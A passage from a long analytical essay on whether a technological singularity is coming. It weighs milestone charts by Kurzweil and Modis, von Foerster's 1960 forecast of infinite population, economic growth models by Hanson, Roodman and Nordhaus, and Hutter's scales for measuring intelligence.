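Philip Winston later illustrated this with four graphs in a post called *The Singularity is Always Steep*. In the first, the curve becomes almost vertical thirty years ahead. When Winston extends it by ten years, the old vertical stretch looks flat and a new one appears at the right-hand edge. The same thing happens when he adds ten more. If a quantity doubles every year, ten extra years multiply it by 1,024, so the top of one graph is only about a thousandth of the way up the next. On a logarithmic scale, the whole curve is a straight line. Kelly concludes that the singularity is "a traveling mirage that moves along with us", and that charts drawn a thousand years from now will still show it approaching.

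People may experience exponential growth as the straight line rather than the steep curve. In a comment on *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a CITP post by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, a reader named Kevin Kenny wrote that people mostly perceive proportional change, which would make each doubling feel about the same size. A clerk might take a minute over a ledger entry, an adding machine two seconds and a punched-card tabulator a hundredth of a second. Each of these steps feels enormous, but nobody would notice if a modern processor gained the tabulator's entire speed.

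Kurzweil accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects differ along the curve. In his Arpanet example, the early and late doublings look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the early ones added 70,000 computers and the late ones 70 million.

This is a good answer to Kelly, because his argument covers only the shape of the curve. A smooth curve can cross a threshold on a definite date if something outside the curve fixes the threshold. Water that warms by one degree a minute, for example, boils at the same moment however we graph its temperature. Kurzweil bases his threshold on the human brain. He estimates that simulating all its regions would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he adopts the higher figure to be cautious. The date on which computers pass that level doesn't depend on the graph either. But the case for a singularity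 then rests on machines matching and exceeding human minds, and the steepness of the curve adds nothing to it.

Kelly had not changed his mind about the curves when he republished the essay in 2026. One reader objected that the argument works for smooth growth but not for a phase transition, in which the rules change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. In a reply that is evidently his, Kelly agreed and admitted that he had conflated the two. He added that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the singularity. He thereby conceded most of what Kurzweil needs for his thresholds.

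### Which histories give a straight line

Kelly also claims, too strongly, that "ANY log-log graph of a function" will show a singularity at the present. If great inventions had arrived every fifty years throughout history, the chart of gaps between them would be a flat line. If invention had been slowing down, the gaps would grow towards the present and the line would slope the other way. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) gives a real example of slowing, describing cosmic evolution as decelerating for the first few billion years of the universe.

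Exponential acceleration doesn't give a straight line on this chart either. If the gaps halved every ten years, an event a century old would have a gap about a thousand times longer than a new one. An event a thousand years old would have a gap 2¹⁰⁰ times longer, and that gap would far exceed the age of the universe. A straight line requires gaps proportional to age, and the pace of events then follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite at age zero. Like Kurzweil, Kelly describes the chart as showing exponential growth, which is probably why Kelly treats it as the same illusion as Winston's curves.

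However, a list-maker can easily produce the straight line without meaning to. Each gap ends with an event that has already happened, so it can't be longer than the age of the event that begins it, and every point lies on or below the diagonal. A one-page list covering ten billion years also can't include many events from each period, so the gaps can't be tiny compared with the ages. The points must therefore fall in a narrow diagonal band. Modis's list has two to four milestones in every tenfold range of age from a hundred years to ten billion. Anyone who chose about three events from each range, for whatever reason, would get much the same line.

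### Memory as the cause

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), found a similar pattern but suggested that it might be an illusion. He took 2040 as the point of convergence, which he called Omega, and counted back in lifetimes of 80 years. The spread of modern humans from Africa falls 512 lifetimes before Omega, the bow and arrow 256, agriculture 128 and writing 64. The intervals keep halving through Greek philosophy and Chinese printing, down to one lifetime for the computers and spacecraft of about 1960 and half a lifetime for the personal computer and the Web. He allowed each date an error of not much more than 10%.

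The fit is looser than it looks, because several entries combine so many events that some will fall near almost any date. The entry for eight lifetimes before Omega, about 1400, includes the Mongol empire, Chinese and European exploration, guns, the Renaissance, printing in Europe and the Reformation. An error of 10% would cover 1336 to 1464. The Mongol empire was at its largest in the late thirteenth century and the Reformation began in 1517, so each misses by nearly 20%.

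Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, admitted that he very much wanted to witness Omega, which might lead him to find patterns that put it within his lifetime. He also pointed out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries and may share a bias. A historian in 1525 might have noticed printing in the West in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The historian would then have expected the gaps to keep halving, to 12, 6, 3 years and so on, and history to converge in 1540.

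Schmidhuber explains this by proposing that people, and perhaps whole societies with their history books, give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length as they recede. The time between two and four lifetimes ago would get about as much memory as the time between four and eight lifetimes ago. Suppose that notable events happen at a steady rate, one every year, and that a historian keeps one event from each of the periods 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and 80 to 160 years ago. The gaps between the remembered events will roughly double with each step back in time. The events will therefore form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, and history will seem to converge on the date when the historian wrote.

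He also mentions a rule under which the total memory for everything older than *n* years is proportional to 1/*n*. If every event takes up the same space, the gaps between events would then grow with the square of their age, and the line would be twice as steep as the one in Modis's data. Giving equal space to periods that double in length fits the data much better.

Selection similar to the effect of memory may also shape the left-hand side of the chart, though its events are too old for anyone to remember. Seven of Kurzweil's entries are successively narrower groups that include humans: mammals, primates, the ape superfamily, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. A narrower group cannot be older than the group that contains it, and biologists have drawn finer distinctions among groups close to us. Tracing a modern beetle's ancestry with equal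 care might also produce milestones that crowd towards the present.

### Benjamin Franklin's chart

If history is really converging on 2040, a careful historian in any century should list milestones whose gaps point to 2040, apart from errors, but if memory produces the pattern, later historians should get later dates of convergence. The table shows the expected gap in years after an event if each gap is half the time remaining until the date of convergence.

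| Date of the event | Real convergence in 2040, any historian | Effect of memory, list from 2000 | Effect of memory, list from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 520 | 500 | 400 |
| 1500 | 270 | 250 | 150 |
| 1700 | 170 | 150 | 50 |
| 1780 | 130 | 110 | 10 |

The agreement among Kurzweil's fifteen lists can't settle the matter because the two columns for modern readers are almost the same. For events more than a thousand years old, moving the date of convergence from 2000 to 2040 changes the expected gap by 4% at most. Only five of Modis's milestones are more recent than that, so nearly all the points on the chart are useless for dating the singularity. A list compiled in 1800 is far more useful, because its last entries would be more than a century apart under real convergence but about ten years apart under the memory rule.

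Kelly says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn a chart of this kind in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening in 1800. Whether Kelly is right depends on which list of milestones Franklin used. With Modis's milestones up to 1800, the last complete gap, from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution, would be 314 years long, while the line predicts about 170 years for an event that was then 339 years old. Franklin would have seen the trend bend away from a singularity, so a chart like this does not always appear to show a singularity at the time it is drawn.

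If Franklin had chosen the events himself, he might well have got Kelly's result. Modis treats steam engines and the political revolutions of the eighteenth century as one milestone. Franklin, who helped write the Declaration of Independence, would hardly have grouped it with James Watt's engine, and he would probably have added electricity and the balloons he saw rise over Paris in 1783. These changes would bring the gaps between milestones close to ten years. Yet the real Franklin did not think the culmination was near. In a 1780 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, he regretted having been born so soon, because science was progressing so rapidly, and then wondered what power people might have over matter in a thousand years.

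The American historian Henry Adams is a better example, because he calculated a date. In 1909 he proposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years had ended in 1900, an electric phase would last about 17 years, and a final phase of about four years would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. This looks like the memory effect, since the date was only 12 years away. But Adams borrowed his rule from physics rather than counting events, and he allowed that a longer mechanical phase would move the end to about 2025. A single case like this is suggestive at best. A proper test would fit a date to each of many lists of great events compiled in different centuries, and Kurzweil's fifteen lists don't provide such a test.

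Even then, a change in the fitted date would not prove that memory caused it. Bellina and colleagues repeat an example from a 1960 paper on world population. Charlemagne, using figures up to the year 800, would have forecast a singularity about 300 years ahead, and Napoleon, using later figures, about 30 years ahead. Population estimates have their own errors, but they don't depend on which events someone chose to list. A fitted date can change simply because it depends so much on the last few observations.

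### What statistical re-analysis adds

Bellina and colleagues give the rate of milestones per year as a hyperbola. For Modis's canonical milestones it is

*rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)*,

where *t* is the calendar year. A separate list of twenty transitions by Alexander Panov gives 1.886/(2027 − *t*). The close agreement is less impressive than it seems, because both lists date from the early 2000s and share many events. List-makers are also wary of calling something a turning point when it has only just happened. If they leave out recent events, the last gaps come out too long, and even a pure memory effect would then converge a few decades after the list instead of on the day itself.

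Adding up the formula's rate from 1995, the date of the last canonical milestone, to 2026 gives a prediction of five more milestones as important as the Internet. Kurzweil's supporters might offer smartphones, gene editing and several stages of AI, while a stricter judge would accept only AI. The prediction fails on the strict count, but nobody set a standard in advance.

The paper also offers a mechanism that would make the acceleration real. In the "theory of the adjacent possible", new things arise by combining existing ones, so each addition increases the number of possible combinations. If *M* is the number of milestones so far, the model says

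*dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M*,

where *ν* sets the time scale and *α* measures how readily combinations succeed. With the fitted value of 0.67 for *α*, each new milestone raises the rate of further ones by 67%, and this produces the hyperbola. Nothing in the equation represents intelligence. The combining could be the work of genes, craftsmen or engineers, none of them cleverer than the last.

The infinity disappears when the authors treat time as a series of steps. At each step the model adds a finite number of milestones to a finite stock, so growth is explosive but the total stays finite on every date, including those after 2029. They conclude that real systems, which are discrete and finite, have no singularity of this sort. The model contains no resource that could run out, so they also reject the inference that an approaching infinity proves progress must soon slow down. In any case, they think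 statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate a reliable date.

Their data on United States patents are a useful comparison because clerks recorded each patent when it was granted, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory of which ones mattered. The number has grown exponentially since about 1900, with no sign of convergence on a date. Patents differ greatly in value, and changes in law and business affect how many people apply for them. The record still supports the modest claim that the number of inventions has risen faster and faster in absolute terms, but it doesn't support hyperbolic growth that converges on a date in our time.

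### Modis against the singularity

Modis never accepted Kurzweil's use of his data. In 2002 he had assumed that all milestones were equally important and defined the complexity each one added as its importance divided by the time to the next, so a rise in added complexity is just a shrinking of the gaps between milestones. He fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic one, which is S-shaped and levels off, and preferred the logistic on grounds of fit and common sense. On that curve, the growth of complexity had already reached its maximum rate. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. Kenny, Felten's reader, argued that the turning point of any logistic curve is nearly impossible to predict until one has almost reached it.

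After Kurzweil's book appeared, Modis's *The Singularity Myth* called its methods "para-science" and criticized them for vague definitions, unchecked data and missing estimates of uncertainty. Modis (2012) calculated that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 than in the twentieth century, and said that such events were already overdue. A decade later, Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that the milestones expected from the exponential trend in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not occurred. Counting from 1995, those dates imply gaps of about 13, 7 and 3 years. If the gaps had kept halving, the series would have ended in about 2021.

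This is the best evidence against reading the line literally, because Modis published the original forecast before the dates arrived. But he also judged whether a milestone had occurred, and his forecast has not done especially well. The update put the next milestone at about 2033. Yet in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone that has already arrived, comparable in importance to the Internet, and expects the next in 2050 to 2052.

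Modis's turning point has also moved. In 2002 he placed the fastest growth in the past, and in 2025 he wrote that complexity itself was reaching its maximum "around our times". Modis (2026), who traces milestones from the control of fire to AI, writes that complexity may be at a historical peak and that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow. A quarter of a century is a small error in a history that long, and the three papers do not measure quite the same thing. But a peak that stays close to the date of writing is open to the suspicion Schmidhuber raised about singularities.

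If AI is the next milestone after the Internet, and is dated to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, both lists gain a point. On Kurzweil's list, the gap after the Web is about 32 years, more than twice the previous gap of 14 years, so progress has slowed. On Modis's list, the gap is 27 years, down from 45, so progress has accelerated. The results differ mainly because Modis has no separate entry for the personal computer.

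## Faster growth without smarter minds

Kurzweil's and Modis's lists differ on whether progress has sped up since the Web because the two men chose different events. Population counts and estimates of economic output depend less on such choices. Population and output have both grown far faster in recent centuries than in earlier millennia, although human brains have hardly changed, so they test whether acceleration is enough for a singularity without smarter individual minds.

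### The forecast of an infinite population

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. Von Foerster's team thought that people might do the opposite, because people can communicate and form coalitions until the whole population acts almost like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition would be better at keeping its members alive, so the growth rate would rise with the number of people:

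*dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)*

Here *N* is the population, and *a₀* and *k* are constants. If *k* is 1, the curve is a hyperbola. The team fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found that *k* was 0.99, which gives

*N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99*

where *t* is the date in years. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero on 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Nobody in this argument has to become more intelligent, since the growing ability belongs to the coalition. The team expected technology to keep everyone fed, so that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

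The World Bank's *Population, Total for World* gives a figure for every year since 1960, which makes it easy to check the formula.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

(The formula's values are for the middle of each year. The last one depends heavily on the exact date of infinity, but moving that date five and a half years later would still leave about 27 billion people in 2025.)

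For more than thirty years, the world's population was higher than the formula predicted. In 1987 the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday* (2026) reports that the population fell below the prediction in about 1993, and the World Bank's figures confirm this. The annual growth rate had peaked three decades earlier, at 2.1% between 1962 and 1963, and has since fallen to 0.9%. The formula predicted that it would reach 2.7% in 1990 and more than 15% in 2020. The forecast looked good for so long because in the 1960s the population grew faster than predicted, and it took decades to lose that lead.

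The doubling times show the break more clearly. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the first billion people to about 1800, the second to 1927, the fourth to 1974 and the eighth to 2022. These doublings took about 127, 47 and 48 years, but the formula predicts only 23 years for the last one.

Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that von Foerster had misunderstood where the growth came from. More children were surviving, thanks to sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease, but families were not having many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and parents tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Education for women, contraception and the move to cities lowered birth rates further. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, said that von Foerster had described population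 growth correctly just as the pattern was ending.

Von Foerster's team suggested avoiding doomsday by halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, which they calculated would hold the population steady. They imagined a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat". The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK, though the population still grows because people live longer and many are young. India and China used force to reduce births, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen anyway.

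Before the 1960s, the measured growth rate of the world's population rose for centuries without any known improvement in individual minds. Public alarm came mostly after the rate peaked. Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, India's forced sterilization campaigns began in 1975, and China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. The people who worried about accelerating growth were still partly right, because the number of people added each year rose from 67 million in 1962–63 to 92 million in 1989–90, even as the percentage growth rate fell.

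If von Foerster's formula had somehow held, it would have met Hutter's definition of a singularity, which requires infinite change but not superhuman intelligence. Its failure doesn't refute the definition, but it shows that a good fit to past data is weak evidence about the future. Von Foerster's team had two thousand years of data and needed to extend the curve by only about 4%.

### Whether farming and industry were singularities

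For most of history, population was a fair measure of what people could do, because better techniques mainly led to more people at the same low standard of living. In the last two centuries, better techniques have also made people much richer, so economists prefer to measure output. Bellina and colleagues use a model in which output grows at a rate proportional to population. As long as population follows a hyperbola, output approaches infinity on the same date as population does. If population levels off, output grows only exponentially.

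In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. Growth therefore accelerated for most of two thousand years, then stopped accelerating at about the time computers began to spread.

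Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the same history into a few long periods of steady exponential growth with relatively short transitions between them. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives doubling times of about 250,000 years for foragers, 900 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. He calls the transitions to farming and to industry singularities, meaning an "overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by dizzyingly rapid change.

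| Era | Doubling time | Growth during a 60-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.02% |
| Farming | 900 years | 5% |
| Industry | 15 years | 16-fold |

If a singularity is simply a large rise in the growth rate, farming is a stronger example than industry, because it made growth more than 250 times faster, while industry made it only 60 times faster. But no farmer could have noticed the change, because the transition took a few millennia and output rose by only 5% in a lifetime, much less than the difference between a good harvest and a bad one. Farming clearly doesn't qualify if a singularity has to be change too fast for people to follow. Industry comes closer to qualifying, since someone who lived through several doublings of output could hardly have missed them, but most people managed to adapt.

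Neither transition would count as a singularity for Vinge, Good or Eden, because neither involved a superhuman mind, unless a whole society can count as one. Kurzweil's definition requires change that is both irreversible and rapid. Both transitions changed human life irreversibly, but whether a few centuries is rapid depends on the comparison. Hanson compares each transition with the doubling time of the era before it. By that standard even a few millennia were quick, because foragers needed a quarter of a million years to double their numbers.

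Hanson's figures for the early eras are very uncertain, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he concedes that the data for the animal, foraging and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He used estimates of world product by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had calculated the early ones from population by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income. For most of the period, the output figures are therefore derived from population, so they cannot independently confirm a pattern in the population data. Before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates, about ten thousand people and about half a million, which are too few to show whether growth was steady between them.

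He found that a sum of four exponential curves missed the data by 1.8% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The exponentials fit better partly because four of them have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has only two or three. Three exponentials gave a visibly worse fit when he added them. The fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no known era and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

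Hanson preferred a version of the model that combines three exponentials, with an adjustable degree of substitution that lets one era replace another suddenly or blend into it. Industry in this version has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy approaches that rate slowly because industry complements farming as well as replacing it. The fit places the midpoint of this transition in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the farming and industrial rates, giving a doubling time of about 12.5 years. World output has recently grown by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so the economy has not so far sped up as this version implied.

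### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson used the earlier transitions to forecast another. If the next one speeds up growth by as much as the last two did, the world economy would double every week to month. He acknowledged that nobody should be confident the pattern will continue. Two transitions are a very small sample to generalize from, and they differ by a factor of four in how much they accelerated growth.

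Hanson's account of what could cause such a jump does not depend on that pattern. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so even a huge improvement in one small sector cannot raise total output much, but an invention that replaces human labour could. Machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing explosive growth. Hanson says this is because most tasks complement one another. When machines took over most of car assembly in the 1920s, for example, they made car design, which people still did, more valuable.

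If a machine could do nearly every human job about as well as a person, a small fall in its price would let it take over a huge range of jobs at once. Employers could then make new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and growing demand for computers would make them improve faster. Hanson says his forecast does not depend on how fast the machines' intelligence increases, because matching people at most important mental tasks "seems sufficient to produce very rapid growth".

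In a 2019 essay inspired by von Foerster's doomsday forecast, also carried by the SSC Podcast (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that extra output used to produce extra people, some of whom had new ideas that raised output further. This feedback loop broke when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. Machines that can do research would restore it, because an economy can turn money into more machines.

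Hanson expects the first such workers to be emulations, or "ems". *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of ems, assumes that people can copy them and run them at different speeds but can make only limited changes to their design. A "kilo-em" runs a thousand times faster than a human and a "milli-em" a thousand times slower. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the economy in Hanson's baseline forecast at least doubles every month. At one doubling a month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year and 17 million times larger after two.

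To a kilo-em, however, a month seems to last a thousand months, or about 83 years.

| Observer | Speed of thought | How long one doubling seems to last |
|---|---|---|
| Milli-em | 1/1,000 | 44 minutes |
| Human in the em era | 1 | 1 month |
| Human in the industrial era | 1 | 15 years |
| Kilo-em | 1,000 | 83 years |

If kilo-ems are typical, the typical inhabitant of the fastest-growing economy in history would experience slower growth than we do. The doubling that ended in 1860 took about 100 years on Christiano's list, so to a kilo-em the economy would seem to grow only slightly faster than it did in the early nineteenth century. This growth would not make ems richer, because extra output would mostly support more workers, as in the farming era. Reason reports that Hanson expects most ems to live near subsistence because copies are cheap and competition is fierce.

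In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson estimates how long such an era would last before ordinary AI, software that does not copy a brain, caught up with people. At the rate of progress he saw at the time, AI would need a few centuries, or about twenty doublings of the economy. If ems arrived halfway through, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. To kilo-ems, those ten months would feel like more than eight centuries, which Hanson considers long enough to be worth studying in its own right.

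When the doubling time falls from 15 years to a month, growth speeds up about 180 times in calendar time but slows down more than fivefold in the subjective time of most workers. Calendar time is a reasonable measure of the effect on the rest of the world, since harvests and human lives happen in calendar time. But in a world where most minds are kilo-ems, only a minority would experience growth as "too fast for people to follow". The acceleration also doesn't require anyone to be more intelligent than the humans whose brains were copied, though Vinge would call these workers weakly superhuman.

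### What economists have tested

Economists have looked for a coming singularity in long histories of output and in recent economic statistics. The two methods give very different dates.

At Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, David Roodman developed a model of long-run output from historical data. His work follows von Foerster, Hanson and the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer had extended the population data to a million years and treated technology as something that growing populations produce. Most earlier attempts fitted a smooth curve and treated the rest as error. In a comment that is evidently his, in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman points out that unless someone specifies how the errors behave, every curve "fits", even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because the errors can absorb any difference.

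Roodman therefore built chance into the growth process. Each period's output depends on the previous level and on random shocks whose effects carry forward, so the model gives a range of likely futures. When he fitted it to output since 10,000 BC, it implied that an explosion to infinity was almost inevitable, with 2047 as the median date. He regarded the infinity as a sign that steady growth may be less stable than it looks, not as a literal prediction. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, output in the model could also collapse.

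Recent growth has been slower than the long history would suggest, but Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. He thinks this time might be different but that nobody can be sure. The forum comment also concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than a verbal argument. The median date therefore deserves little weight. Von Foerster's curve also gave a date, shortly before the growth it described stopped accelerating.

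In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2021) asked whether the economy shows signs that information technology is about to cause an explosion in growth. A draft of the paper defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate that doubles the economy in 3.8 years. This definition doesn't require superhuman intelligence, although Nordhaus discusses superintelligent machines as a possible cause.

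Growth can accelerate even if innovation doesn't. In a typical simulation quoted in Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model*, output growth speeds up greatly, although the number of workers stays constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour, is 1.25. Because this is above 1, capital receives a growing share of income as it improves. A 10% improvement in capital adds about 3% to output when capital earns 30% of income, and about 8% when it earns 80%. Reinvesting the extra output raises growth further.

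The draft tests for this process in six ways, with data up to 2014.

| What a coming singularity should show | Result | Time left, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour substitute easily, with an elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Negative | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | About a century |
| Capital per unit of output is rising ever faster | Negative | |
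| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive | More than a century |
| Productivity growth is rising outside information technology | Negative | |

The last test addresses an objection by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics miss much of the progress in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus accepts that statisticians have underestimated some gains, such as those from mobile phones. But if computers and software were improving much faster than the figures show, the industries that use them should be producing more than their recorded inputs would explain. He found no broad rise in this unexplained output.

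Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". The first test matters most for his model, because output will not explode if people remain essential for even a modest range of valuable tasks. Cheaper arithmetic has transformed calculation, but further gains add little because the economy already spends little on it. He notes that nineteenth-century employers paid a premium for people who could add columns of figures quickly, and that demand for this skill has since vanished, but the rest of the economy did not explode as a result.

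One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity* accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity and said that, judging by economic arguments alone, the chance of one by 2100 would be somewhat under 50%. But the participant doubted some details of Nordhaus's model and thought that even a singularity a century away would be one of the most important facts about the future.

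The tests can detect a gradual approach, in which capital replaces labour task by task. They would be less useful in Hanson's scenario, in which machines stay slightly too expensive for most jobs and then become cheap enough for nearly all of them. Capital's share might hardly move until shortly before the jump. Extrapolating for a century also assumes that replacing labour with capital will get no easier, but machines with general abilities would make it easier. Nordhaus's results describe the economy up to 2014 well, but they cannot rule out a sudden change later.

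In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a threshold that is easier to picture. They ask what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. If we measure progress by output and take 3% a year as normal growth, output increases about 19-fold in a century. Doing that in ten years would require growth of about 34% a year, which is well above Nordhaus's 20% but far below a doubling every month.

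However, output may be a poor measure of the inventions they have in mind. Anyone counting a century's inventions directly would have to decide which ones mattered, as Kurzweil and Modis did. "A century of progress" also needs a baseline rate, because the last hundred years brought much more invention than the hundred before, and a threshold based on the earlier century would be too low.

Their phrase doesn't specify how intelligent the machines must be. If research output rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many human-level researchers would be enough for a tenfold rise in progress. But Hanson notes that economies have become much larger in recent decades without growing much faster, which suggests that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, offsetting the advantage of having more people look for them. That tenfold rise might then take a hundredfold or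 thousandfold rise in effort. Enough human-level minds could still supply that effort, but only if someone could manufacture them.

### Whether ordinary growth already raises intelligence

These cases all assume that people became more productive without becoming more intelligent. Hanson questioned this assumption in his response to Chalmers's paper, where he argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. Chalmers had concluded that, unless something prevents it, machines will eventually be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Hanson replied that we are heading for that level of intelligence anyway. Average IQ test scores rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and cultural and economic development also makes communities more capable. Given enough time, he argued, these trends would raise intelligence to any level.

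Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time involved, since Chalmers's argument concerned the next few centuries. A rise of three IQ points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years. That might make people somewhat more intelligent than today's most intelligent human, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human. Ninety points is also a generous estimate, since the rise in scores has stopped or reversed in several rich countries, and psychologists disagree about how much of it reflects greater intelligence rather than more practice with abstract problems.

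Chalmers took economic and cultural development more seriously. Hanson had observed that over the past 100,000 years communities have already made a leap comparable to the one from mouse to human, and suggested that faster growth could bring another within centuries. Chalmers objected that Hanson gave no argument for "this enormous speed-up".

In Hanson's account of growth modes, output doubled about seven times in the farming era and ten times in the industrial era up to 2008. Foragers added less than half a doubling in the earlier part of the 100,000-year period. If about seventeen and a half doublings accompanied the first leap, the same number at one every 15 years would take about 260 years. That is within Chalmers's time frame, and growth would only have to continue at its industrial rate.

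The calculation depends on the assumption that a community's intelligence rises by a fixed amount each time its output doubles. If so, more than half of the first leap came in the industrial era, and today's world is already above the world of 1750 by more than half the gap between a mouse and a human. That may be a fair description of the difference in what each world could build, cure or calculate, but a capable person from 1750 could learn to live and work in our world within a few years, which no mouse could do in a human one.

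## What would make superhuman intelligence real

Saying that a community's intelligence has risen by more than half the gap between a mouse and a human requires a scale of intelligence on which distances are meaningful. If the scale is arbitrary, so is any claim that intelligence is exploding. Some philosophers also think a machine could do extremely well on every scale and still have no intelligence of its own.

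### A chess program that approaches perfection

Hutter considers a world that contains nothing but noughts and crosses. Anyone can learn to play it perfectly, so nobody in that world could become more intelligent than a perfect player, however fast computers became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but the search is far too long for any real computer. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

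Hutter's two scales for chess skill show how much depends on the choice of scale. In the table, the best program at time *t* has skill *t*, where 1 is perfect play. The last column adds a logarithmic version of his rescaled score.

| Time and skill, *t* | 1/(1 − *t*) | Logarithm (base 10) of 1/(1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

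Hutter prefers the first column because a program that gains 0.001 on that scale is only a tiny bit better. He thinks a perfect program is a thousand times more intelligent than one with a skill of 0.001, not infinitely more. In his terms, "numerical" intelligence (the score) goes to infinity here, but "real" intelligence, which is what people would intuitively call intelligence, does not.

However, Hutter does not specify what the skill score counts, and the second column can be more useful. If *t* is the share of a program's moves that contain no mistake, then 1/(1 − *t*) is the average number of moves per mistake. A rise in skill from 0.99 to 0.999 then means one mistake in a thousand moves instead of one in a hundred. If a task takes a thousand steps and any mistake makes the whole task fail, the weaker program would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts and the stronger one more than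 once in three. The infinite entry in the last row only means that a perfect program never makes a mistake.

Changing the scale can also make an explosion disappear. Chalmers warns that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), noting that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. (A logarithm would not remove the infinity from the chess example, as the third column shows, but going back to the first column would.) Chalmers therefore accepts only measures that agree reasonably well with people's intuitive judgments of intelligence.

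None of these changes affects the order of the programs. A machine that is better than every human at chess is better on all three scales. The spacing of the scale therefore affects claims about how far a machine has passed the human level, or whether intelligence is exploding, but not the claim that the machine has passed it. That claim does depend on which abilities the scale covers. This makes Vinge's criterion, the arrival of minds greater than ours, easier to apply than one that requires infinite growth.

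### A score for every possible machine

People agree on what counts as winning at chess, but not on what counts as intelligence in general. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine, animal or person. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. For example, an agent might guess how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and win a dollar for each right guess. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its strategy.

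The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on the simple ones:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)*, summed over every *μ* in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
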